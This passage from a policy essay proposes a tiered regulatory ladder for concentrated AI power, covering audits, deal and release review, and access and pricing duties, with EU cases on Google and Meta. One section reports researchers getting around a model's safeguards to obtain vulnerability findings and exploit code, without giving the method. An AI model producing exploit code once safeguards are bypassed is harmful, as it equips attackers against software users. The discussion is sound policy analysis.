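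An adverse finding in Illinois also has limited consequences. The auditor explains any material departures from the rules and may recommend improvements, but the Act does not require the developer to adopt them. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own safety framework, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The $3 million maximum equals about 16 minutes of Firm A's AI revenue, which is $100 billion a year.

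The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has a better procedure. If a very large platform's audit is not fully positive, the platform has one month to set out how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or explain why it will not.

The response to a concentration audit that finds problems should depend on what went wrong. If Firm A had understated its capacity, the regulator would correct the figure and recalculate the firm's tier from the original reporting date. If its internal controls were weak, the regulator would set a deadline for fixing them. If it refused access, the regulator would use the highest plausible estimate of its capacity until the firm proved a lower one. Fines for false figures should be a percentage of revenue, as they are under the Digital Markets Act. A 1 per cent fine under that Act would cost Firm A at least $1 billion.

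### Whether disclosure is worth having

Disclosure alone may change very little. If Firm A announced tomorrow that it owned a quarter of the world's AI chips, its customers would depend on it as much as before. Khan makes a similar point about OpenAI's proposal, in which audits and reports can detect a failure but somebody still has to decide what to do about it. Disclosure laws can also demand little of developers. The California State Assembly notes that SB 53 sets no particular standard for a developer's precautions and requires the developer only to explain "whether and how" it manages the risks. There is also a political danger that legislators who pass a disclosure law will feel they have dealt with the problem.

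The higher tiers depend on the figures that disclosure and audits produce. Firms also dispute figures much more forcefully once a costly remedy depends on them, so it helps to have several years of audited reports from before the dispute.

Companies should have to disclose only information that a later decision will use. The law should specify which higher-tier decision each item supports, and the regulator should drop any item that nobody has used after, say, three years. That would also limit the burden on smaller companies. Khan worries that audits could make it harder for start-ups to enter the frontier, but a start-up with 1 per cent of computing capacity and few dependent customers would not have to file a concentration report.

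A concentration audit should also be easier to start than a safety audit. Khan points out that hardly anyone is qualified to audit frontier AI safety yet, and that some risks have no agreed method of measurement. Accountants already know how to trace leases, contracts and shareholdings, and engineers can count chips. The reports on unreleased models and control of instructions need rarer skills, so a regulator could introduce them a year or two after the rest.

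## The second tier: mandatory review of deals and releases

A regulator may learn from an audited report that Firm A has bought a rival, but only after the deal has closed. A firm on the second tier would need clearance before taking certain actions. A reviewing body would examine each action first and could prohibit it or attach conditions. The waiting period is called a standstill.

Merger law already requires review of large deals. In the EU, companies may not complete one until the European Commission clears it, and the deal counts as cleared if the Commission misses its deadline. Those rules apply to any buyer whose deal is big enough, whereas the second tier would depend on the buyer's position, so it could cover smaller deals and some arrangements that are not mergers.

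A standstill is most useful for actions that are hard to reverse. A court can order a company to sell a business it has bought, but by then the two may share staff, software and customer contracts. Team hires are even harder to undo, since nobody can order engineers back to the start-up they left. A developer can withdraw a model within hours if it runs only on the developer's own servers, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

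### Which deals to cover

Two existing laws make powerful technology firms report deals that ordinary merger rules might miss. One is the EU's Digital Markets Act, which in Article 14 requires firms designated as gatekeepers to report acquisitions of any size. The duty covers only deals that transfer control of a business, and it does not require firms to delay closing them. The Commission passes the information to national authorities, which can ask it to investigate. Since a September 2024 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, however, a national authority can refer a deal only if its own law allows it to review that deal, so a gatekeeper can report an acquisition that no authority has the power to stop.

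Britain's rule covers more. A firm with strategic market status must report a deal worth at least £25 million if it raises the firm's stake in a company with UK links to or past 15 per cent, or past 25 or 50 per cent. The firm cannot complete the deal until five working days after the Competition and Markets Authority accepts the report, which gives the authority enough time to decide whether to investigate but not to judge the deal.

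| Action | Digital Markets Act | UK reporting duty | Proposed second tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a whole company | Report | Report and wait | Clearance |
| Buying 20% without control | Not covered | Report and wait | Clearance if the target is an AI, chip or cloud company |
| Hiring most of a team and licensing its technology | Only if it amounts to taking over a business | Not covered | Clearance for the payment to the old employer |
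| Exclusive contract for computing capacity | Not covered | Not covered | Clearance above a set size and length |

The second row matters a great deal in AI, because cloud companies have often invested in laboratories instead of buying them. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received equity, rights to a share of revenue, and some rights of consultation, control or exclusivity. The laboratories had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services. If Firm A invested $10 billion and got $8 billion back as cloud fees, it would gain a stake and a committed cloud customer for a net $2 billion, plus the cost of providing the service.

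FTC staff warned that these partnerships could make it harder for other developers to obtain computing capacity and engineers, raise the cost of switching cloud provider, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lack. Their report did not find that any of the partnerships broke the law. The effects they warned of depend largely on the terms of the contracts, so a review should examine those terms as well as the size of the stake.

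Hiring a whole team can have much the same effect as an acquisition. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and paid to license its technology. The British authority decided it could treat this as a merger, and cleared it in September. The European Commission also considered it a merger, but after the court ruling the member states that had referred the case withdrew their requests, and the Commission dropped it.

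A standstill on the hiring itself would be unfair to employees, who should be free to change jobs. The regulator could instead review the licence fee paid to their former employer, because without that fee the employer's investors would have little reason to let the whole team go.

### What a reviewer of deals should look for

Market shares are a poor guide to the deals that matter most here. Suppose Firm A, with 25 per cent of computing capacity, buys a start-up with 0.2 per cent. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises by only 2 × 25 × 0.2 = 10 points. But if the start-up makes software that lets customers move their models to other companies' chips, the deal gives Firm A control over the easiest way for its customers to switch to a competitor.

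The European Commission's draft merger guidelines of April 2026 would address such cases directly. They would make entrenching a dominant position a separate ground for objecting to a merger, according to Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation* (2026). The Commission could object if the buyer gained assets that made it harder for competitors to enter its main market or its wider group of linked products. The draft also drops a 2008 safe harbour for deals with a market share under 30 per cent and a concentration index under 2,000. In a case about Booking Holdings, now on appeal, the EU's General Court accepted that even a small increase in market share can do serious harm where network effects are strong.

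The draft adds a safe harbour, the "innovation shield", for deals involving innovative start-ups. One condition is that the deal leaves at least three independent competitors with comparable capacity to innovate. Khan counts about five frontier laboratories, so one could buy another and still leave three competitors. Mayer Brown reports that officials have indicated they will probably revise the shield. Whatever they decide, firms on the second tier should not benefit from it, because dominant firms keep their position partly by buying promising start-ups.

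### The Fable 5 episode

Review of model releases has a much shorter history. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that asked agencies to design a voluntary scheme. Under the scheme, developers could give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

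Ten days later the government stopped a release anyway. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export-control order arrived on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

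The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models the company tested could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also refuses harmless requests more often.

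On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*, CNN). His department reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (The AZB, *Anthropic Export Controls*).

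In practice this was a release review, but it had no statutory basis, published threshold or deadline. Anthropic could not know which test it had to pass. Much of the detailed account comes from the company itself. Amazon's involvement is also awkward because it invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing capacity, but also sells competing models. Nothing suggests that Amazon's researchers acted in bad faith, but a reviewer that relies on evidence from competitors needs a rule for checking that evidence before acting on it.

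The government did act quickly, which a 30-day review would not have allowed. A law could keep that speed by permitting an emergency halt that lapses after, say, 14 days unless a judge extends it. To keep the June order in force past 26 June, the government would then have had to present its evidence in court.

### A FINRA for AI, and its competitors

The episode led companies and officials to seek a more orderly process. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body, funded by brokers, that writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). His paper, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes that developers submit models for testing up to 30 days before release if they exceed certain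 benchmark scores. Submission would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan for a regulator reporting to the SEC, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory body has since stalled.

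Congress has several alternatives. Senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Their draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A House bill, the American AI Security Act, would require a review by the National Security Agency (NSA), according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Anthropic's draft bill goes furthest in protecting developers. Only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and only by asking a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

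| Proposal | Reviewer | Time for review | If the reviewer runs out of time | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days, voluntary | The developer may release | Nobody |
| Hassabis's standards body | Industry-funded body under federal oversight | Up to 30 days | Not addressed | The developer, once passing is mandatory |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | The developer may release | The developer generally has to follow NSA recommendations |
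| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce Department and a judge | No standstill | The model stays available | The government |

Tam's overview of frontier AI rules, *United States*, notes that none of the federal proposals for mandatory review had become law by late November 2026. Democrats won majorities in both houses that month, which may improve the proposals' chances. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that one business group has already asked for the government to have authority to halt models that pose catastrophic risks.

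All four proposals in the table deal with dangerous models. Holding back a release can worsen power concentration, because a 60-day review would extend the developer's internal lead by up to two months. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) would also require safety evaluations of models that developers use only internally.

Early access can also create power. Under the June order, the government and the developer together choose the trusted partners who get a model first. A bank that can search its software for weaknesses a month before its competitors has an advantage, and so do those who choose which bank gets access. The second tier should therefore require firms to give notice when they begin large-scale internal use of a new model, and should impose a standstill only on exclusive or preferential access. A separate safety law should govern whether a model is safe enough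 to release, and it should apply to all firms, however powerful.

### The clock and the burden of proof

For deals, the EU's merger timetable is a reasonable starting point. It allows 25 working days for an initial review and 90 more for cases that raise serious concerns. The review period should start only when the filing is complete, or a firm could use up the time by withholding documents.

If the reviewer misses the deadline, the rules must treat the deal as either approved or rejected. Automatic rejection would let officials block a deal without giving a reason, and a government could use that power to extract favours. Under automatic approval, an overworked or timid agency may let harmful deals through. Approval is the better default, but it should be less final than a reasoned decision. The regulator could reopen a deal for up to two years after it was approved by default, whereas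 an explicit clearance would be final unless the firm had supplied false information.

When a second-tier firm buys a competitor or a company that its competitors rely on, it should bear the burden of proving that the deal will not strengthen its hold on the market. The firm knows its own plans far better than the regulator does, and its measured position already gives reason for caution. It might show, for example, that a binding contract will keep competitors' access on the same terms. For other deals, the regulator should have to prove harm. Representative Jayapal's charter framework would instead ban cross-shareholdings and exclusive bundling deals outright, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A ban is quicker to apply, but it would prevent a small laboratory from trading shares for computing capacity that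 it could not otherwise afford.

### Delay, capture and the cost of undoing a deal

Reviewing a deal in advance is worthwhile if

p × U > D,

where p is the probability that the review stops a harmful deal, U is the extra cost of dealing with that harm later, and D is the cost of the delay. If a delay costs $5 million and undoing a bad merger costs $1 billion, review pays for itself as long as it stops more than one deal in 200. These figures are invented, but for acquisitions by a handful of very large firms the real ratio is probably favourable too. U is also easy to underestimate, because a regulator may never manage to undo the deal.

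Delay harms releases more than deals. The lead on Epoch AI's index has typically lasted about seven weeks, so a model that waits 60 days could be out of date before anyone can buy it. If every frontier developer waits equally long, their order doesn't change, but developers outside the review system gain on them. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, made this complaint after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, describing America as "tying itself in knots", according to Claims Journal.

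The other serious drawback is capture, in which firms come to control their reviewer. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies that bond issuers pay. They propose funding the writing of safety standards entirely from outside the industry, and tying companies' funding commitments to guaranteed access, including to internal models, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports a different worry from FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, that companies will use safety concerns to lobby for rules that work as a "moat" against competitors.

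To prevent capture, Thomas would give independent governors a majority of two or three on the industry body's board, much like FINRA's, which has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. The supervising agency would decide which developers are covered, because incumbents on the industry body would otherwise choose criteria that suit them. The agency could also write a rule itself if the industry body failed to produce an adequate one. Thomas prefers this arrangement to an ordinary agency partly because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, but could not remove the board.

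These safeguards might work for testing models, but they would not make an industry body fit to review deals. Its members would judge their competitors' acquisitions and might see those competitors' plans. Thomas's scheme also needs an antitrust exemption so that developers can coordinate on safety, and Hassabis would let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if necessary. There may be good safety reasons for a slowdown, but a cartel also involves a few dominant companies agreeing to limit what they produce. A competition authority independent of the industry should therefore review deals. It should publish its reasons for each decision, and the firm, its competitors and its customers should all have a right to appeal.

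## The middle tier: access, interoperability and common-carrier duties

Clearance for new deals does not affect the power a firm already has. Even if Firm A never bought another company, its rivals and customers would still need its chips and models and have to accept the terms it offered. A firm on the third tier keeps everything it owns but has to let others, including competitors, use some of it on terms it does not fully control.

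### Four different duties

People who want to "open up" a technology company may have any of four duties in mind.

| Duty | What Firm A would have to do | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Access to an input | Rent out computing capacity, license data, or let other companies build products on its model through an interface | Competitors that lack the input |
| Interoperability | Let rival assistants work with its devices and apps as well as its own assistant does | Makers of products used alongside Firm A's |
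| Portability | Let customers take their chat histories, files and settings elsewhere in a usable form | Customers who want to leave |
| Common carriage | Serve every lawful customer on reasonable, non-discriminatory terms | Customers it would rather refuse |

If a hospital ran its appointment system on Firm A's model, portability would let it take its records and settings to another supplier, and interoperability would let patients book through a rival's assistant. With access to the model, a software company could offer the hospital a competing system. Common carriage would stop Firm A from cutting the hospital off in retaliation for its director's criticism of the company in the press.

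Common carriage, which the law has long imposed on railways and telephone companies, limits a supplier's power most directly, because a company that must serve everyone cannot threaten to cut off a newspaper or a ministry. But common carriage does little for customers who want to switch suppliers. Portability is meant to help them, but it does little if no other supplier has enough chips to serve them.

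Whether any of these duties works depends on small details. European Commission staff explain that under the Digital Markets Act, gatekeepers must let users move their data free of charge and in real time, and users can authorise another company to collect it. A single download would be of little use to someone trying a second assistant while keeping the first, because it would be out of date the next day.

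### Android and Google's search data

On 27 January 2026 the European Commission opened two proceedings to specify how Google must meet its existing duties as a gatekeeper, and it adopted a decision in each on 16 July. The decisions are binding but carry no fines, because they spell out a duty without ruling on whether Google has broken it, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

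The first decision concerns interoperability. About 60 per cent of European mobile users have an Android device, on which Google's assistant, Gemini, can do things other assistants cannot. The European Commission's Q&A page, *Alphabet specification proceedings*, lists 11 features that Google must open to rivals. Users will be able to wake a rival assistant by voice while the screen is off, let it see what is on the screen, or have it fill a supermarket basket in the background. Rival assistants can also run their own small models on the phone under the same conditions as Google's.

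Google must provide this access for free and make it as effective as the access its own services get. It may not hide the option in awkward settings or reserve it for the phone's default assistant. When Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, it must give rivals access to that function at the same time.

Google must make most of the changes by 1 August 2027, but it has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. The underlying duty has applied since March 2024, so rivals will have waited almost three and a half years for most of the access it requires.

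The second decision gives rivals access to an input, Google's record of search queries and clicks. Google has had more than 90 per cent of the European search market for decades, and it uses this record to improve its results. According to the European Commission's companion page on search data, also titled *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google's original offer to share the record removed between 90 and 100 per cent of unique queries and excluded AI chatbots, and hardly any rival took it up.

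From January 2027 Google must share anonymised data on queries, clicks, views and rankings with other search engines, including chatbots that search the web. An applicant needs at least 50,000 average monthly users in the EU and must have operated there for two years or, if it is newer, have raised more than €50 million. An independent auditor checks the applicant's safeguards before it receives any data, again within six months, and then at least yearly. These conditions are reasonable for companies that handle people's searches, but they exclude a start-up that has a better idea and no users yet.

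Before sharing data, Google removes names and exact times, suppresses queries that contain rare terms, and places each user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. Recipients must also keep the data in a segregated environment. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission hits the nail on the head* describes this requirement as one of the changes to the April draft.

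The International Center for Law & Economics' *Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026), a response to the draft, objected that suppressing rare queries makes the data less valuable. This loss matters because a small search engine probably already sees plenty of common queries but lacks examples of unusual ones. But rare queries are also the most likely to identify somebody.

Recipients may use the data only to improve their search services. They may not train general-purpose AI models on it or systematically copy Google's results. The decision will therefore help a rival chatbot search the web, but it will not directly improve the chatbot's underlying model.

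Responses to the draft measures disagreed on whether Google should have to help its rivals at all. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) expected the data to lower the barriers rivals face from scale and network effects. *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Proposed Measures for Google Search Data* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, argued that the Commission was treating Google as a public utility, inviting free riding and creating competitors instead of protecting those that are already efficient. That description is fair, but it is a weaker objection to a response ladder, which is meant to reduce dependence on one company even if that company earned its position.

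Google has asked the EU's General Court to annul both decisions. The company says the decisions would force it to share private search histories "without sufficient anonymization" and weaken Android's security, according to the Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing*. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the Android action to 28 September and still listed it as pending in early December.

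Google also wants temporary relief, reportedly a suspension of the data-sharing duty. It would have to show a credible case, serious and irreparable harm, and that the balance of interests favours it. The law firm Macfarlanes (*The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper*, 2026) thinks Google has a stronger claim than ByteDance had when it failed to get TikTok's designation suspended, because nobody can take back search data once rivals have it.

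### WhatsApp and the American search case

The Commission acted faster against Meta, using ordinary competition law. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), Teresa Ribera, who heads EU competition policy, explained that Meta had let AI assistants serve users on WhatsApp, as travel agents and other businesses do. People could talk to ChatGPT or Perplexity inside the app. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban these assistants, and from 15 January 2026 its own assistant was the only one left on WhatsApp.

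After the Commission intervened, Meta let the rivals back onto WhatsApp for a fee. Ribera said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition*. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access, as the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) announced. Meta had five working days to return to the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, according to Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants*. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first.

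Interim orders of this kind are rare. PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* reports only one earlier example under the same regulation, against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019. The Commission argued that newcomers could still challenge large companies in the market for assistants, and that the damage would be hard to reverse later. In its full decision, it also rejected Meta's claims that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified the ban, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

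The order came less than five months after the ban took effect. The Commission could act quickly because the order restored an arrangement that had already worked, so it did not have to design an interface or calculate a price. A ladder could likewise require a firm entering the third tier to maintain the access it already gives others, and the regulator could then take longer to work out any new requirements.

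Meta objected that the order gives some very large companies a paid product for free (Moon, 2026, *EU orders Meta to stop blocking rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp*). The objection has some merit, since half of the complainants are American AI companies and OpenAI has little need for a subsidy from Meta. But charging large rivals a fair price would meet the objection without excluding anyone.

In the United States, a court ordered access to search data only after a long antitrust case. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, and a federal judge later found that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he refused to order a sale of Chrome but required Google to give qualified competitors a copy of part of its search index and some data on how people use its search engine, with a technical committee to help enforce the judgment. Both sides appealed in early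 2026. The European duty required no finding that Google had broken the law, which makes it the better precedent for tiers of intervention based on a firm's position.

### When the law orders a firm to share

American courts are reluctant to force a company to deal with its rivals. Under the essential facilities doctrine, a monopolist may have to share something that competitors need and cannot reasonably duplicate, if sharing it is feasible. Lower courts have applied it, but the Supreme Court noted in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that it had never endorsed the doctrine.

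Trinko, a law firm, sued because Verizon gave rival telephone companies poor access to its local network. The Court held that this did not violate antitrust law. It reasoned that forced sharing can discourage both the owner and its rivals from investing, and that it makes judges act as planners who set prices and terms. Forced sharing may also encourage collusion, because competitors have to negotiate with each other.

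These are serious objections to having courts order access. But the Court also thought the doctrine unnecessary where an agency can order access, as telephone regulators could under a 1996 statute. *Trinko* therefore leaves legislators free to create an access tier and gives them a reason to put a specialist regulator in charge.

Under European law, whether a dominant company must give a rival access depends partly on whether it has done so before. If it has never supplied the rival, it generally has to start only when the rival cannot do without its product. The Commission can meet a lower standard when the company withdraws access it once gave, as lawyers at Steptoe explain in Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?*. This rule protects businesses that relied on an open platform, but it also rewards companies that stay closed. A developer that kept its best model for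 its own products would be harder to challenge than one that had sold access and then stopped. An access tier based on measured position would treat both developers alike.

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue for regulating AI with the tools governments have long used on networks and utilities. They describe AI as a stack of chips, cloud computing, models and applications, in which a company that dominates one layer can favour its own business in the next. Their proposed remedies include requiring companies to serve customers without discrimination, separating layers and creating public alternatives.

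The comparison to utilities works well for cloud computing, which many customers buy as a fairly standard service. It is less convincing for models, which change every few months and differ in what they do well. A regulator would have to keep redefining what counts as equal access to a model, which it doesn't have to do for a kilowatt-hour of electricity.

### What rivals should pay

An access duty has little effect unless the price is also regulated, because a firm that can set any price can exclude anyone by charging too much. Regulators mainly choose between two pricing rules. A cost-based price covers the owner's cost of providing access, plus a reasonable return on capital. The efficient component pricing rule, which the economists William Baumol and Robert Willig developed for regulated utilities, adds the profit that the owner loses when a rival takes its customer.

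Suppose Firm A sells a legal research assistant for $100 a month. Running the model costs $40 per customer, including a reasonable return, and the product built around it costs another $30, leaving a $30 margin. A rival that wants to build an assistant on the same model can make the surrounding product for $20.

| | Cost-based | Efficient component rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rival pays Firm A | $40 | $40 + $30 = $70 |
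| Rival's own cost | $20 | $20 |
| Lowest price it can charge | $60 | $90 |

Under the efficient component rule, Firm A earns $30 whether it serves the customer itself or lets the rival do so, so it has less reason to obstruct the rival. The rule also admits only rivals that can supply the surrounding product for less than Firm A can. A rival that needed $35 to supply it would have to charge $105 and would find no customers.

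However, the $30 margin may come from Firm A's market power. If competition would have driven the price of the assistant down to $75, then $25 of the margin is monopoly profit, and the rule makes every rival pay it to Firm A. The rule is acceptable when a regulator already controls the retail price, but no regulator controls the price of AI products. A ladder meant to reduce power should therefore start with access prices based on cost.

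The Commission chose this approach for search data. The price is based on what sharing the data costs Google, not on what Google believes the data is worth, according to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*. Google can recover the extra cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a return no higher than its average cost of capital. It can ask for a further margin in exceptional cases, such as when the recipient is as large as a gatekeeper. That margin would answer Meta's complaint about subsidising very large companies.

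Google's cost split is harder on small companies. Recipients share the yearly common costs equally, so if these came to €6 million and six search engines took part, each would pay €1 million whether it had 60,000 users or 60 million. If three dropped out, each of the others would pay €2 million. Charging recipients at least part of the bill in proportion to their users would make it less likely that small ones leave first.

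Pricing a model is also harder than pricing search data. Google collects queries by running its search engine, whereas a model developer spends large sums on training, and some of that work fails. If four projects cost $1 billion each and only one produces a useful model, a price that covers just the successful project leaves $3 billion unrecovered. The access price should therefore include a share of the cost of failed projects, because otherwise companies would do better to wait for a rival to succeed and rent its model.

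### The record from telephone networks

Regulators have tried access duties on a large scale before. From the late 1990s, governments in Europe and America made former telephone monopolies rent out the copper lines into people's homes, a policy called local loop unbundling. Rivals could then sell broadband without laying their own lines.

Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, in *Unbundling the Incumbent* (2015), studied the results across the United Kingdom. Many companies entered, but their entry increased broadband subscriptions only in the early years. Their entry kept improving service quality after that, because they competed by offering better service than the incumbent. Cable networks, which had their own lines, increased both subscriptions and quality.

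Results for investment are less favourable. Grajek and Röller's *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (2012), which used data on more than 70 operators in 20 countries, found that access rules discouraged investment by incumbents and by individual entrants. Total investment by entrants still rose because there were more of them.

Some regulators had hoped that rivals would rent the incumbent's lines until they had customers, then build their own networks. Bacache, Bourreau and Gaudin tested this idea in *Dynamic Entry and Investment in New Infrastructures* (2014), using data from 15 European countries between 2002 and 2010. They found no evidence that renting lines led companies to build new networks, and weak evidence of a smaller step, from reselling the incumbent's service to installing their own equipment on its lines.

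These findings conflict less than they seem to because the British study measured what customers received, while the other two measured what companies built. A government can be fairly optimistic about access if it mainly wants better service, but less so if it wants independent suppliers.

The investment results probably matter more for AI than they did for telephones. Most of the copper lines were already in the ground, so sharing them could not discourage anyone from laying them. AI chips become outdated within a few years, and an owner that expects to share the next generation at cost may order fewer of them. A regulator should therefore be quicker to require access to data and interfaces, which the firm produces anyway, than to computing capacity. If it does require access to capacity, the price should compensate the owner for the risk of building it.

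### When access is dangerous

Wider access to a powerful model also increases the number of people who could misuse it. A common-carrier duty appears to add to this risk, since refusing customers is one of a developer's main safety measures. A rule that entitled every lawful customer to Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Anthropic's Fable 5, would have been reckless.

The best answer is to base customers' access on how thoroughly they have been checked. Anyone could use the version with full safeguards. A business that wanted large volumes would have to prove its identity and describe its product, and only organisations that passed a security audit could use a version with fewer restrictions. Equal treatment would apply within each level, so Firm A would have to treat a rival that passed the audit as it treats its own product teams.

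No level of access should include the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run the model without supervision and remove its safeguards, whereas Firm A can suspend a customer who uses the model through an interface.

Whoever performs the checks could also use them to keep competitors out. The Android decision offers a sensible compromise. For five sensitive features, including letting an assistant operate other apps, Google may set objective privacy and security conditions but not commercial ones. Independent third parties will certify applicants along with Google, and each application must get an answer within four weeks. Under the search-data decision, by contrast, Google itself reviews applicants' eligibility. Google's first offer shows the risk. It removed nearly all unique queries, which protected users' privacy but also made the data useless to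 rivals, and an outsider could not easily tell which effect Google intended.

Checks on customers leave open whether to allow distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Distillation may reduce power concentration by letting rivals catch up cheaply. But it can also reproduce dangerous abilities without the safeguards, and it lets a rival copy an expensive model for the price of a subscription. The Commission's ban on systematically copying Google's search results suggests a reasonable default, in which Firm A could forbid distillation but the regulator could lift Firm A's ban for subjects that the safety authority considered harmless.

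A vetted customer can still leak or misuse what it receives. If the safety authority concludes that a capability is too dangerous for any outside company, it should also ask why Firm A may sell products that use that capability. Otherwise the safety exception would give Firm A a monopoly on its most valuable capabilities.

### Tenants, and service that quietly gets worse

A rival that builds on Firm A's model competes with Firm A's products while depending on Firm A's infrastructure. If Firm A had to rent out a fifth of its computing capacity on five-year contracts, it would still own the chips when the contracts ended, and the renters might have no other supplier.

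The search-data decision is meant to prevent permanent dependence. Each recipient can have the data for at most five years and gets it at least seven days late, which should push it to develop its own technology. The telephone studies suggest that many tenants will not do so, particularly if they would have to buy data centres. A time limit would ruin these tenants if they had no other supplier, so an access tier for AI should combine time limits with portability, which would let tenants move to whichever supplier is available.

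Firm A could also comply formally while giving its rivals a worse service. It might answer their requests more slowly at busy times or send some of them to a cheaper model. A rival might not notice for months, because a model's answers vary anyway.

Regular testing can expose this. Suppose an inspector runs the same 1,000 tasks through Firm A's assistant and through a rival's account, and the model completes 80 per cent of them in one case and 74 per cent in the other. The standard error of the difference is

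√(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019,

so a gap of 0.06 is about three times what chance would typically produce. With only 100 tasks the standard error would be about 0.06, and the same gap would prove nothing. The inspector should also record response times, failed requests and limits on use. The tests would have to run through ordinary customers' accounts without warning, or Firm A could recognise them and give them better service.

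A monitoring trustee could do this work. Competition authorities already use these independent experts, who are paid by the company, to check that it keeps promises made in merger cases. As with auditors, the regulator should appoint the trustee and set the fee.

### Who sets the terms and settles disputes

The regulator should write the main rules, including the pricing formula and the safety levels, and the firm should publish a standard offer that follows them. The search-data decision divides the work in roughly this way, with Google preparing the licence, the cost estimates and a final price according to a formula and timetable that the Commission has fixed. A standard offer spares small companies from bargaining individually with a firm that has far more lawyers.

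Some disputes will remain, mostly about money. An arbitrator could settle these quickly by asking each side for a final figure and choosing one of the two. If Firm A asked for $70 in the earlier example and the rival offered $42, the arbitrator would probably pick $42 because it is close to cost. Knowing this, Firm A would have reason to ask for less. The method suits prices better than technical terms, where both proposals may be unworkable.

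Regulators' responsibilities can also overlap. The Commission has prescribed how Google must anonymise search data, but national data protection authorities still supervise how companies handle personal data. European Law Blog's *Overlapping GDPR and DMA Competences to Assess Anonymisation* discusses what happens if one of these authorities finds the prescribed safeguards inadequate even though Google has followed them exactly. The Commission's decision does not settle this. With AI, the competition regulator might order access that a safety authority then forbids, so the law should say in advance which decision prevails. The safety authority's decision should prevail when the danger is specific and documented, and there should be a deadline for reviewing that decision.

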